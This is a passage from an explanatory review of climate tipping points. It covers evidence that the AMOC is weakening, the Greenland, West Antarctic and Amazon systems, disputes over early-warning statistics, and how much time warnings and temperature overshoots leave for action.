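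The estimated trend also depends on the method. Xing and colleagues found their steepest decline at 16.5°N, where the array's standard calculation gives a slight strengthening. The results differ mainly because the two calculations assume different depths at which the water is at rest, and because the new one excludes the eastern side. The agreement between latitudes is good evidence of a change in the west, but the western declines overstate the weakening of the whole circulation.

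### The cold patch south of Greenland

Because direct records are short, the argument about whether the AMOC has already weakened depends heavily on the warming hole, a patch of cooling water in the subpolar gyre. Rahmstorf and Caesar argue that a weaker AMOC is the cause. Climate models predict cooling in this region when the AMOC weakens, and one study found that only models with a weakening AMOC could broadly reproduce both the cooling and the freshening there.

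They also reply to three challenges:

- Some researchers attribute the patch to the atmosphere. Rahmstorf and Caesar respond that this result comes from simplified models without a moving ocean, and that in the real ocean the exchange of heat with the air has damped the temperature changes over recent decades.
- A 2025 study by Terhaar and others inferred from heat exchange with the air that the AMOC has not declined since the 1960s. Rahmstorf and Caesar object that it ignored heat stored in the ocean and relied on modelled exchanges that no direct measurements constrain.
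- Latif and others concluded that natural variability has dominated since 1900. This is compatible with a smaller underlying decline.

Rahmstorf and Caesar accept that any single indicator supports at most medium confidence. But they consider it very likely that the Atlantic circulation has weakened by 2 ± 1 sverdrups since the mid-twentieth century. They base this on many indicators that point the same way, including salinity, deep temperatures, sediments and the Gulf Stream's position.

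The agreement among the indicators is impressive, but they are less independent than they look because most rely on relationships with the AMOC that researchers found in climate models. McCarthy and Caesar (2023), in *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening based on climate models*, showed that models and observation-based reconstructions differ in the size of past AMOC trends, and often in their direction. An error that the models share could affect several indicators at once.

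The relationship between the patch's temperature and the AMOC may also change as the AMOC weakens. *Regime shifts of AMOC-sea surface temperature relationship* (2026) examines simulations in which the AMOC declines from about 24 sverdrups to under 10 by the end of this century. The patch's temperature first becomes more sensitive to the AMOC and then less, mainly because the atmosphere's response changes. The same amount of cooling could therefore correspond to different amounts of weakening at different times, so the patch is reasonable evidence that the AMOC has weakened but a poor measure of how much.

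### Weakening is not the same as tipping

The AMOC may weaken more than most models project. Live Science's *Nations need to prepare now* describes an April 2026 study in Science Advances by Portmann, Swingedouw and others. The study projects that the AMOC will be about 51% weaker in 2100 than its 1850–1900 average, with a range of 43% to 59%. This is about 60% more weakening than earlier model estimates.

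Portmann and colleagues compared several ways of using observations to correct the models' projections. If models with a certain pattern of temperature and salinity in today's Atlantic tend to project a larger decline, the observed pattern can indicate which projections are more credible. The best method used surface temperature and salinity across the Atlantic, with a form of regression that limits the weight on each variable to avoid fitting chance patterns. It reduced the prediction error by 79% compared with the standard approach.

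This can correct errors that show up in today's ocean surface, but not an error that all the models share in how the AMOC responds to warming. The range is therefore probably too narrow. Laura Jackson of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, told Live Science that it is still an open question which projections are most likely.

A 51% weakening would be serious for Europe's climate whether or not the AMOC tips. It would not by itself show that the AMOC had tipped, because a circulation can weaken in proportion to the forcing and recover when the forcing falls. Van Westen and colleagues propose distinguishing the two in simulations by dividing the loss of flow by the cumulative change in freshwater forcing over the same period. In their collapse, the AMOC lost 8 sverdrups in a century while the rate of adding fresh water rose by only 0.03 sverdrups. Over the century, that rise added 1.5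 sverdrup-years of water beyond what the starting rate would have supplied. The ratio is 5.3 per year, so feedbacks caused most of the weakening. In an earlier experiment that added 1 sverdrup of fresh water for 50 years, the AMOC lost 18 sverdrups, a ratio of only 0.36 per year. The circulation became very weak in both cases, but in the earlier experiment the fresh water was directly responsible.

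Stefan Rahmstorf, who co-wrote *The AMOC is weakening*, nevertheless told Live Science that an AMOC as weak as the study projects would very likely be on its way to a full shutdown. He and Caesar note that in recent climate models, a circulation that falls below about 10 sverdrups tends to shut down. By contrast, *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, a paper from October 2026, describes a circulation that can recover even while the ice keeps melting. A threshold of 10 sverdrups would be simple to monitor but a risky trigger for SAI if the models are wrong about what happens below it.

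### Britain's attempt to build a warning system

The most ambitious attempt to turn such measurements into warnings is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. It began in 2025 as a five-year, £81 million programme (National Oceanography Centre, 2025). ARIA's *Forecasting Tipping Points* page now gives a budget of £114 million and a goal of a basic working system by 2030.

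The programme concentrates on the Greenland ice sheet and the subpolar gyre, the system of currents that contains the cold patch. ARIA considered including the whole AMOC and Antarctica but decided this would spread its effort too thinly. It defines tipping in the gyre as a self-reinforcing weakening or loss of deep mixing, in which surface water sinks. ARIA chose the gyre partly because it could tip within decades. The gyre is closely connected to the AMOC, but a warning about the gyre would not necessarily be a warning about the AMOC.

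ARIA funds 25 teams, 16 of them working on sensors. Their projects include measuring the ocean through subsea cables, using small autonomous vessels, and monitoring the ice with cosmic-ray detectors. McCarthy and colleagues found that temperature and salinity at a single deep point off the American side of the Atlantic capture about 60% of the slow changes in the AMOC, which could make monitoring much cheaper. But cheap sensors will have to be very accurate, because a salinity error of 0.004 there would shift the estimated flow by one sverdrup, and the target accuracy of today's instruments is 0.003.

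After 18 months, ARIA's programme has mostly produced components of an early warning system. ARIA's *From signals to decisions* (2026) lists new records of the North Atlantic, instruments for extreme conditions, better models of the ice and ocean, and methods for separating signals from noise. The second phase is meant to connect these components, from ocean measurements through forecasts to possible responses. Applications for it closed on 2 December 2026, and ARIA plans to demonstrate an early version of the connected system on a real decision in late 2027.

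Talks with people in government, finance and fisheries also led ARIA to change the programme's central question. The original question was when a system might tip and with what consequences. The question is now which decisions depend on better information about tipping, and by when they must be made. ARIA does not claim it will be able to predict an exact date, and it accepts that a reliable warning may prove impossible.

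The 2027 demonstration can test whether forecasts reach people in a form they can use, and researchers can check forecasts made a few years ahead against what happens. Neither test can show that the system would recognise an approaching tipping point unless one occurs. The larger difficulty is keeping the measurements going for long enough. Separating a human-caused trend from natural variation may take until the 2040s or later, well after the programme's funding ends. ARIA is already looking for partners and a permanent institution to continue the measurements.

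## Ice sheets and the Amazon: how record length limits the signal

Twenty years of direct measurements are too few to judge the AMOC, and ice sheets respond even more slowly. *Monitoring the Multiple Stages of Climate Tipping Systems from Space*, a 2025 review of satellite data, notes that most of an ice sheet's response to warming may take centuries. Amazon rainforest vegetation can recover from a dry spell within months or a few years, so forty years of satellite data can contain dozens of recoveries in the forest but only a fraction of one in an ice sheet.

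### Recovery time and record length

A record has to be long compared with the time the system takes to recover. Held and Kleinen's formula for the minimum length of a record can be rearranged to show how accurate a given record is:

- relative error in the restoring rate = √(2 × recovery time / record length)

The table applies it to 40 years of data, roughly the length of the satellite record:

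| Recovery time | Error with 40 years of data | Record needed for a 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 4 years |
| 1 year | 22% | 50 years |
| 10 years | 71% | 500 years |
| 100 years | over 200% | 5,000 years |

The formula is only approximate when the error is large, but an error near 100% means that the record cannot show whether a system recovers. Measuring a slow ice sheet daily instead of yearly would add hardly any information about its recovery.

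Each figure in the table is for a single estimate. To show that recovery is slowing, an analyst needs at least two estimates from different times, which requires an even longer record.

*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) also lists, among the conditions for a skilful warning, that the forcing must change slowly compared with the system's own response. Ice sheets today do not meet this condition. If an ice sheet recovers over centuries, a data window long enough to measure its recovery would start well before industrial warming began and average over very different conditions.

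Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated what happens when the forcing changes too fast. The model was a simple equation for a vanishing valley, with an initial recovery time of half a time unit, and the forcing moved it to its threshold in 7.5 units. Across 10,000 simulated copies, autocorrelation approached 1 and variance rose sharply only long after the system had crossed the threshold. In single records, the only kind available for a real ice sheet, the rise was much weaker. Recovery in this example was fast compared with the forcing, so the warning would be harder to detect in a slow ice sheet under rapid warming.

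Global Tipping Points (2023) counted 33 studies that looked for early warning signals in real climate data, and only six of them covered the frozen parts of the Earth. Three of the six found a signal, two had mixed results and one was inconclusive.

### Greenland's sinking surface

As Greenland's ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. The strength of this melt-elevation feedback depends on how quickly air warms with descent, typically about 0.6°C for every 100 metres. Ice flow opposes the feedback, because thinner ice flows away more slowly. The ice sheet is stable as long as the reduction in flow outweighs the extra melting.

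Boers and Rypdal (2021) looked for a loss of stability in the Jakobshavn Glacier basin in central-western Greenland, the fastest-melting of Greenland's ice basins according to the American Physical Society. The satellite record is too short for this, so they used about 150 years of melt rates inferred from ice cores. Both the variance and the lag-one autocorrelation of melting had risen, and they concluded that this part of the ice sheet was close to a tipping point.

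The result covers one region rather than the whole Greenland ice sheet, and it gives no date for tipping. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Parts of Greenland may be on the verge of tipping*, Boers stressed that hysteresis means temperatures would have to fall considerably, towards pre-industrial levels, before the ice regained its height of recent centuries.

Even a 150-year record is short for this purpose. If the ice takes ten years to recover, the formula above gives an error of about 53% for a 70-year window, and only two such windows fit into the record without overlapping.

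### Rising variance without a loss of stability

In September 2026, Robel, Holly and Ambelorun published a rebuttal, *Illusory early-warning signals of Greenland Ice Sheet destabilization*, arguing that neither indicator is a reliable warning for Greenland. They first examined a detailed reconstruction of the surface mass balance (the snow the surface gains minus the ice it loses) from 1940 onwards. The reconstruction keeps the height of the ice fixed, so the melt-elevation feedback cannot operate.

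Variance still rose over 63% of the ice sheet and fell over 16%. Warming lengthens the season in which bare ice is exposed. Bare ice is darker than snow, so melting then depends more on how sunny the summer is. Autocorrelation, by contrast, fell over 57% of the ice sheet and rose over 12%. It fell even at the ice-core sites where Boers and Rypdal had found a rise.

Robel and colleagues then built a simple model of the ice. With the signs rearranged, it is:

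- dh/dt = −M − ah, where M = βe^(λT) and T = T_air − Γh

Here h is the change in the ice's thickness, M is the melt rate and T is the temperature at the surface. The constant a is the strength of the stabilising effect of ice flow, Γ is how fast air cools with height, and β and λ describe how melting depends on temperature. A small change in thickness then fades at this restoring rate:

- γ = a − λΓM

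The first term is the stabilising flow and the second is the melt-elevation feedback. As warming increases M, the restoring rate falls, and the ice becomes unstable when that rate reaches zero. The model therefore has a tipping point with critical slowing down.

Variance rises in this model simply because melting grows exponentially with temperature, so the same swing between a cool summer and a warm one has a larger effect in a warmer climate. The size of the fluctuations in melting is roughly proportional to average melting, M, so their variance is roughly proportional to M². A 58% increase in average melting would therefore raise the variance by about 150% even without the feedback, which is roughly the rise in the simulations. Variance rose significantly in more than 98% of the simulations, including those far from the threshold.

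Autocorrelation was no more useful, rising in about half of the 150-year simulations and falling in the rest. The ice responds slowly, which produces swings lasting several decades that look like trends. Rises became slightly less common closer to the threshold, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Slower recovery should make successive years more alike, but the fluctuations were also growing at an accelerating rate, which lowers the correlation between them.

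The two sides measured slightly different things. Boers and Rypdal calculated autocorrelation from a normalised measure of melt on a logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, so it should remove much of the automatic rise in variance. But the record is still short, so the objection about autocorrelation is the stronger of the two. If a rise is as likely as a fall at any distance from the threshold, a rise in a single 150-year record is very weak evidence.

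Robel and colleagues note that some models indicate that the Greenland ice sheet has already lost its stability, while others project that it will remain stable for many more centuries under future warming.

A reliable signal would also not show what was about to happen. Lohmann points out that Greenland's ice sheet has several stable states in simulations, including one where only the northern ice survives and one where only the southern ice does. Slower recovery in the west could precede partial or complete loss of the ice sheet, and finding out which requires the kind of detailed model that statistical signals were meant to replace.

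### The instability of ice that rests below the sea

In West Antarctica, the threat comes from the ocean. About 80% of this ice sheet rests on ground below sea level that slopes downwards inland, according to *Repeated loss of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet's Amundsen Sea sector*, a study from November 2026. Near the coast, the ice lifts off the seabed at the grounding line and continues as a floating ice shelf. The shelf slows the glacier behind it by pushing back against the ice.

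Warm deep water melts the shelf from below. As the shelf thins, it holds the glacier back less, so the glacier flows faster, thins and begins to float further inland. This moves the grounding line into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and so discharges more into the sea. Unless extra snowfall makes up for the loss, the grounding line retreats again. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. It can continue until the grounding line reaches a place where the bed rises or the glacier gets enough support from its sides or its shelf.

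### Three tipping points in a model of Pine Island Glacier

*The tipping points and early warning indicators for Pine Island Glacier* (Rosier, Reese and colleagues, 2021) tested whether slowing recovery could give advance warning of this instability. Pine Island and its neighbour Thwaites account for most of Antarctica's current ice loss.

Rosier and colleagues used a computer model with the glacier's real shape and bed. Starting from a steady state, they slowly raised the melt rate beneath the ice shelf, by about 0.4 metres per year every 250 years. To give the glacier the small disturbances the method needs, they added realistic natural variations based on about 130 years of Pacific temperatures, which influence the ocean near the glacier.

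Over about 10,000 simulated years, the glacier tipped three times. The first two events each raised sea level by about 20 millimetres. Rosier and colleagues confirmed that both were tipping points by reducing the melt rate and finding that the glacier recovered only at a lower rate than the one that had tipped it. The third event came when melting was slightly more than double its current rate, equivalent to ocean water about 1.2°C warmer than at the start. The whole glacier collapsed, and ice loss within the modelled area raised sea level by about 100 millimetres. The glacier did not regrow even when the researchers returned melting to its lowest level.

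Rosier and colleagues used the flow of ice across the grounding line because the volume of ice changed too smoothly to show how fast the glacier was recovering. Autocorrelation and detrended fluctuation analysis both rose before all three events and came close to their critical value of 1. Variance also rose, but its rise before the first two events could easily have been chance. Surrogate records matched the rise in all three indicators together less than 2% of the time for the first event and less than 0.5% for the other two.

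These results required a 300-year window moving along 600 years of data. The warnings became less reliable when the window was shorter than 200 to 300 years. They also failed for the two smaller events when it was longer than 500 years, because the extra data came from a time when the glacier was still far from tipping.

Alexander Robel, who later led the Greenland rebuttal, refereed the paper for *The Cryosphere* and objected that a 300-year window is of little use when observations cover only about 40 years. Rosier and colleagues agreed that such a window was "not necessarily useful" with existing data, but replied that a shorter one might be enough in some cases. In a guest post for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Rosier (2021) accepted that the satellite record is probably too short to contain the signal.

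The warning also marked a later point than the threshold. The glacier responded so slowly to rising melt that the melt rate passed its critical level well before the collapse began. In between, the glacier could still have recovered if melting had fallen back below that level. The indicators reached their critical value near the end of this period, when little time was left to prevent the collapse.

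Faster warming would probably make detection harder. Rosier and colleagues kept the forcing slow partly so that one tipping event would finish before the next began. Under faster forcing, several events could merge into what looked like a single retreat. A rougher bed also made predictions less accurate in a simpler version of the model, although the error was only about 5% for the roughest bed with a reported figure.

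Geological records cover longer periods but in less detail. *Decadal-scale onset and termination of Antarctic ice-mass loss during the last deglaciation* examined debris that icebergs dropped on the seabed during earlier episodes of rapid ice loss. Autocorrelation and variance rose before some episodes, but not most. Recovery could still have slowed before the others, because the sediment record may be too coarse or noisy to preserve the signal.

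Physical precursors may be more practical here, as they may be for the AMOC. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts*, a 2025 review, cites simulations in which today's rates of ice loss are a precursor to the collapse of particular West Antarctic glaciers, but it describes the lead time as uncertain.

### Whether West Antarctica is already committed

When a precursor is already visible, the threshold may already have been crossed. Thwaites Glacier contains enough ice to raise sea level by 65 centimetres. The grounding line in its fastest-flowing sector has retreated about 25 kilometres since the 1990s, according to *Sea-level contribution from Thwaites Glacier doubles in an observation-constrained ice-sheet model*, a study from October 2026. As with a weakening AMOC, fast retreat alone does not prove that a glacier has tipped.

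The strongest recent case that parts of West Antarctica are already committed to losing ice comes from a study led by Ricarda Winkelmann. Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026) describes how the researchers simulated the long-term response of 18 Antarctic basins as global temperature rose in steps. They found that about 40% of West Antarctica's ice may already be committed to long-term loss at today's warming. The basin containing Thwaites and Pine Island had one of the lowest thresholds and may have crossed it, though the loss would still take centuries.

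Other work places a possible point of no return in the future. Nicola, Garbe and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining the onset of future irreversible retreat of Thwaites Glacier, Antarctica*, used an ice sheet model to find where the grounding line of Thwaites would have to be for its retreat to become irreversible.

Winkelmann and Julius Garbe worked on both studies, and the results are compatible. The 2026 study examines what would eventually happen if today's warming continued, while the 2025 study examines how far the glacier can retreat before it can no longer recover. The climate could already be too warm for Thwaites to survive in the long run, even if the glacier has not yet retreated past the point of no return.

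In *Thwaites Glacier loses ice even without ocean melting*, Williams, Trevers and colleagues (2026) used three ice sheet models to simulate 150 years with no melting by the ocean. Pine Island Glacier thickened and advanced to the seabed ridge it had rested on before the 1940s. Thwaites kept losing ice, though more and more slowly.

Some of the present loss from Thwaites must therefore be a delayed response to past conditions. Williams and colleagues conclude that no amount of ocean cooling alone could restore the ice Thwaites has already lost, but they state that this does not commit the glacier to irreversible retreat. Pine Island's recovery does not prove that it is below its threshold either, because a glacier that has tipped can still recover if the forcing falls far enough. Zero melting is a much larger reduction than any realistic policy would achieve.

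All of this evidence comes from models of the ice rather than from critical slowing down, and the answer depends on how well the models represent the seabed, the ocean and the ice shelves. The threshold may already have been crossed without a recognised statistical warning, which gives governments a reason not to wait for one.

### Lost resilience in the Amazon

The Amazon does not have the same problem with record length. Its main amplifying feedback involves rain. Trees return rainwater to the air, and some of it falls again further inland. Losing trees to drought, fire or clearing dries the forest downwind, which may kill more trees and eventually leave savanna-like vegetation.

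Boulton, Lenton and Boers (2022), in *Pronounced loss of Amazon rainforest resilience since the early 2000s*, used satellite measurements of vegetation from 1991 to 2016. Their main measure was vegetation optical depth, which is how strongly plants weaken microwaves passing through them. It depends largely on how much water the plants contain. They divided the forest into grid cells, excluded those with human land use, and calculated lag-one autocorrelation for each remaining cell in five-year windows.

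Boulton and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the Amazon rainforest had been losing resilience since the early 2000s. IHU Unisinos (2022), a Brazilian university institute that reproduced their results, gives a Kendall's tau for the average autocorrelation of 0.59 from 1991 and 0.91 from 2003, the latter indicating an almost unbroken rise.

Five years would be far too short a window for an ice sheet. But if vegetation recovers in about two months, the formula gives an error of 26% for one grid cell over that window. Averaging over many cells reduces the error, though by less than it would if the cells were independent, because neighbouring cells share the same weather.

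This advantage applies to the vegetation recovery that satellites observe. Savanna takes much longer to replace a whole forest, which is probably why Clarke and colleagues estimated that the Amazon responds no faster than its forcing changes. Quick fluctuations in the canopy's water content may not fully reflect that slower process.

### The dispute over satellite data

The main objection is that a change of instruments can raise autocorrelation by itself. No single satellite covers 1991 to 2016, so the long record combines several sensors, and newer ones are usually less noisy. Random measurement errors are unrelated from one reading to the next, so they make successive values less alike. If the true autocorrelation is 0.60 and errors account for 30% of the variance, the measured value is 0.42. If a better sensor reduces the errors to 10%, the measured value rises to 0.54, although the forest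 has not changed.

Blaschke, Nian and colleagues (2023) raise this concern about the earlier results in *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest resilience*. They also warn of possible bias from optical sensors, which record reflected light and are blocked by cloud, and from human land use that earlier studies missed.

To avoid these problems, they analysed vegetation optical depth from single sensors and excluded areas of human activity more strictly. They also replaced autocorrelation over time with spatial correlation, which measures how closely each place varies with its neighbours. When a connected forest is losing stability, a disturbance in one place affects the places around it more, so neighbouring areas should become more alike.

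Blaschke and colleagues still found an overall loss of resilience until about 2019, most pronounced in the southwestern and northern Amazon between 2002 and 2011. The finding is valuable because it does not depend on merging sensors and uses a different indicator. But each sensor covers only a short period, and the Amazon had severe droughts in 2005 and 2010. A widespread drought affects neighbouring areas together, so it might raise spatial correlation even if the forest had not become less stable.

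There is fairly good evidence that parts of the Amazon have become slower to recover, but it is less certain that the whole forest is approaching one tipping point. Lohmann notes that a forest spread over varied conditions may reorganise into patches, or lose some regions while others survive, rather than collapse as a whole.

### Four systems that appear less stable

*Destabilization of Earth system tipping elements* (Boers, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Geoscience, reviews evidence on the Greenland ice sheet, the AMOC, the Amazon and the South American monsoon, the seasonal winds that bring much of the continent's rain. According to a summary by the Planetary Security Initiative, the review concludes that observations suggest all four have lost stability in recent decades and moved towards thresholds that unmitigated warming could cross. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate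 Impact Research's *Four major Earth system components are losing stability*, the researchers acknowledge that the exact thresholds remain uncertain and call for a global monitoring system.

Seeing the same change in four systems is more worrying than seeing it in one, but the four results are not independent. Boers co-wrote a main study of each system, and Lohmann points out that all of those studies assume the same kind of tipping point, a vanishing valley. An error in the shared method could affect them all. The strength of the evidence also varies. Robel and colleagues have since challenged the Greenland result, and the AMOC result depends on disputed fingerprints. The Amazon has the best data relative to how quickly it recovers, and its result has held up with a different indicator.

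West Antarctica is not among the four, even though parts of it may be closest to irreversible loss. Whether researchers find a statistical signal in a system depends partly on whether it has suitable records, so a list of detected signals can't be used to rank systems by danger.

The four systems also affect one another, which can distort the signals. According to the Planetary Security Initiative's summary, slowing in one system can spread to another and cause a false alarm there. A sudden change in one can also tip another with little or no warning.

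Ashwin and colleagues examined the second problem in a model where a slow system drives a faster one. While the slow system is stable, the fast one may show no warning signs. Once the slow system starts to tip, conditions for the fast one change much more quickly, and past trends are no longer a guide. Warning of the second event may then be possible only for about as long as the first collapse takes. For example, if an AMOC collapse lasting a century tipped a rainforest, there might be at most decades of warning, however slowly greenhouse gases had built up beforehand.

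## How much time a warning leaves

A correct warning can still come too late. People need time to confirm it, choose a response and carry it out, and the system has to remain recoverable for at least that long.

### The time budget

Du Plessis and colleagues divide the time around a tipping event into four periods. The lead time runs from the warning until the system crosses its threshold. The decision delay lasts until someone chooses an action, and the action delay lasts until that action takes effect. The reversal window is the time after the crossing in which a strong enough action can still return the system to its original state.

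Their scheme starts when forecasters issue a warning. Forecasters first need time to establish that a signal is real, so a full budget should start when the signal appears and include a confirmation delay. Measuring the lead time from that earlier moment, prevention is possible only if:

- confirmation + decision + action ≤ lead time + reversal window

The three delays together must not exceed the time before the crossing plus the time after it in which the system can still recover. Even early action can fail if it is too weak, though Du Plessis and colleagues note that a failed attempt may still postpone the tipping.

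### A signal 25 years ahead

In simulations, the Gulf Stream jumped north 25 years before the AMOC began to collapse. If scientists took 10 years to confirm such a signal, governments took 5 years to decide what to do, and the action took 10 years to have enough effect, these delays would use up all 25 years. The action would take effect just as the system crossed its threshold, with no time to spare unless there was a reversal window.

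The table changes one number at a time:

| Change from this case | Years to spare |
|---|---|
| No change | 0 |
| Signal comes 9 years ahead | −16 |
| Signal comes 41 years ahead | +16 |
| Confirmation takes 1 year | +9 |
| Confirmation takes 38 years | −28 |
| Decision takes 1 year | +4 |
| Decision takes 15 years | −10 |
| Action takes 2 years | +8 |
| Action takes 35 years | −25 |
| System can recover for 20 years after crossing | +20 |

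Some of these values come from research, and the rest are illustrations. The lead times of 9 and 41 years are the ends of the uncertainty range for the other simulated AMOC precursor, the minimum in freshwater transport. A year might be enough to confirm an abrupt jump that satellites can detect, whereas the decline RAPID has measured will take about 38 years to reach twice the noise. Thirty-five years is the time one modelling study, described below, allows for cutting emissions to net zero.

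Cutting a year from any delay helps equally, so the delays that vary most, here confirmation and action, matter most. The time taken to decide matters less, although political obstacles could stretch it far beyond 15 years. For slow systems, the reversal window can matter more than everything else.

People can shorten the delays, but they cannot lengthen the lead time. Acting on weaker evidence reduces the confirmation delay but causes more false alarms. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest that forecasters could first issue only the information a decision depends on, and send a detailed assessment later.

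The stages can also overlap. If governments start deciding and preparing as soon as the signal appears, the action can take effect after 15 years, leaving 10 to spare. Checking the signal finishes in year 10, in time to cancel the action if the alarm was false, but a false alarm would still waste several years of preparation.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

A system that has just crossed its threshold has lost its stable state but hasn't yet moved far from it. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, calculated how long such a system can wait for the forcing to fall back. If the forcing rises smoothly to a peak and then falls, the system avoids tipping when:

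- d × R × t² ≤ 16

R is how far the forcing exceeds the threshold at its peak, and t is how long it stays above the threshold. The constant d describes how strongly the system responds near the threshold. To be exact, d is the square of the restoring rate, divided by the remaining distance to the threshold, measured just before the crossing.

Because t is squared, quadrupling the exceedance halves the safe time. The ball in the valley helps explain why. When the valley has just disappeared, a nearly flat stretch remains where its floor was. The ball's speed across this stretch is proportional to R and the stretch's length is proportional to √R, so the crossing time is proportional to √R/R, or 1/√R.

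Ritchie and colleagues illustrated the law with a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. Winds from the ocean bring moisture, which falls as rain and releases heat, and the heat strengthens the winds. Air pollution can weaken this loop by reflecting sunlight. In the model, the monsoon shuts down if the region reflects more than about 53% of incoming sunlight for long enough, compared with 47% today. The monsoon survives about 30 years above this threshold if the reflected share peaks half a percentage point over it, but only about 15 years if the share peaks two points over. The model is too simple for these figures to guide policy.

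In the earlier example of a system that reaches its threshold after 200 years, d is 1, so by the same law the system can withstand an exceedance of 0.01 for 40 years or 0.04 for 20 years. Governments could not spend all of this time deciding, because reversing the forcing takes most of it. If the forcing crosses the threshold at its original speed of 0.005 a year and then follows the smooth arc that the law assumes, it must be back below the threshold within about 23 years. It therefore has to start slowing down at the crossing and start falling about 12 years later.

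The law assumes that the forcing changes slowly compared with the system and exceeds the threshold only slightly. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) shows that high, fast overshoots are more likely to cause tipping than the law implies. Random fluctuations can also tip a system during an otherwise safe overshoot, or before the forcing reaches the threshold, so "safe" means only that tipping is unlikely.

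Ritchie and colleagues point out that analysts could estimate d from autocorrelation, which also serves as a warning signal. But they would also need to know how far the system is from its threshold, and the statistical methods have failed to establish that distance for the AMOC.

### Fast and slow tipping elements

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied the law to simple models of four tipping elements. In each scenario, global warming passes a threshold and later settles at 1.5°C. For this case they rewrote the law in terms of the system's recovery time, which can be rearranged as:

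- safe time above the threshold = 4 × recovery time / √χ

Here χ is the peak exceedance as a fraction of the gap between 1.5°C and the threshold, and the recovery time is how long the system takes to recover at 1.5°C. If the peak exceeds the threshold by a quarter of that gap, the safe time is eight recovery times. That is 8 years for a system that recovers in one year and 800 years for one that recovers in a century. An ice sheet recovers too slowly for 40 years of satellite data to measure its recovery, but the same slowness gives it the longest safe time.

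The models gave these results:

| Model | Assumed threshold | Overshoot it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Polar ice cap | 2°C | A peak of 3°C, if warming settles at 1.5°C within 400 years |
| AMOC | 4°C | A peak of 6°C, if warming settles at 1.5°C within 1,200 years |
| Indian monsoon | About 4°C | Decades or only years above the threshold |
| Amazon rainforest | Above 3.5°C | Decades or only years above the threshold |

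A long, small overshoot can be worse than a short, large one. In the AMOC model, when warming exceeded the threshold by 1°C and took about 3,500 years to settle, the flow fell from 9 sverdrups to 2 and did not recover. When warming exceeded the threshold by 2°C but settled within 1,150 years, the flow weakened only temporarily.

Fast and slow elements can also have different outcomes in the same scenario. When warming peaked at 5°C and returned to 1.5°C in 120 years, the ice cap survived and the forest died. When it peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to return, the ice cap disappeared and the forest survived, because warming never reached the forest's threshold. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that fast elements determine how high warming can safely peak, while slow elements determine where it can safely settle.

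The ice cap result is only a rough guide to Greenland. The model includes the feedback in which shrinking ice exposes darker ground or water that absorbs more sunlight, but it omits the melt-elevation feedback. The Greenland ice sheet would take 1,000 to 10,000 years to collapse, which suggests that it also has a long reversal window. But an overshoot is safe only if warming eventually settles below the threshold, which Abrams and colleagues estimate could be as low as 0.8°C for Greenland. If the true threshold is below 1.5°C, even a fast return to 1.5°C would not save the ice sheet.

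The generous limit for the AMOC is also doubtful because it assumes a fixed threshold of 4°C, but van Westen and colleagues found that the threshold can be much lower when carbon dioxide rises quickly.

Ritchie and colleagues also treated each element separately, although tipping in one could push another towards its threshold. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) extends the calculation to linked systems, where the safe limit also depends on how strongly the systems interact and how much their speeds differ.

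The largest practical problem is lowering the temperature. A safe overshoot requires cooling the planet as well as halting warming, and Ritchie and colleagues accept that existing technology may not be able to cool it as fast as some of their scenarios require. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), Cox, a co-author of the study, said it means there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change. Lade, another scientist, worried that people could misread the study as permission to wait a century before acting.

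### Actions that can wait and actions that cannot

In 2009, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock tested whether a warning would leave enough time to prevent an ecological shift. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010), they used a model of a fishery's food web that could shift abruptly because of overfishing, which managers can reduce quickly, or shoreline building, which destroys habitat that takes a long time to restore.

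The warning indicators did not increase much until the shift had begun, so they gave effectively no lead time, and success depended on how long the shift could still be reversed. Cutting fishing could still prevent the shift at that stage if managers responded very quickly, but restoring habitat worked too slowly. Environmental Research Web (2009) reports that restoration had to start at least 45 years before the shift would otherwise have begun.

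Biggs and colleagues recommend that researchers define a critical level of an indicator at which managers should act, instead of only testing whether the indicator has risen. Agreeing on that level in advance would shorten the time managers take to decide, but habitat would not recover faster, so restoration would still have to begin long before the warning.

This is a single model of a fishery, but the distinction also applies to climate policy. Cutting emissions is more like restoring habitat than cutting fishing, because reaching net zero takes decades, and even then the temperature roughly levels off instead of falling quickly. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) could cool the planet much sooner, although faster cooling might not stop every kind of collapse.

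### Whether an AMOC collapse is already committed

A June 2026 study by Holden, Lenton and others estimates a 10% to 23% chance that the world is already committed to an AMOC collapse. Simms (2026) reports in New Scientist that the researchers ran 21 simulations of 300 years each, varying the rate of Greenland melting and the year emissions peaked, from 2005 to 2135. After the peak, emissions fell to net zero over 35 years while Greenland's melt rate stayed constant. They counted the AMOC as collapsed when the circulation survived only at lower latitudes and no longer carried heat far north.

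Thorsson (2026), in *AMOC collapse may already be locked in, new study suggests*, describes the simulations as large ensembles, so the probabilities probably come from running each scenario with many versions of the model and counting how many showed the AMOC collapsing.

| When emissions peak | Greenland's contribution to sea level by 2100 | Chance of eventual collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54 mm | 10% |
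| 2025 | 274 mm | 23% |
| 2100 | Low-melt assumption | 80% |

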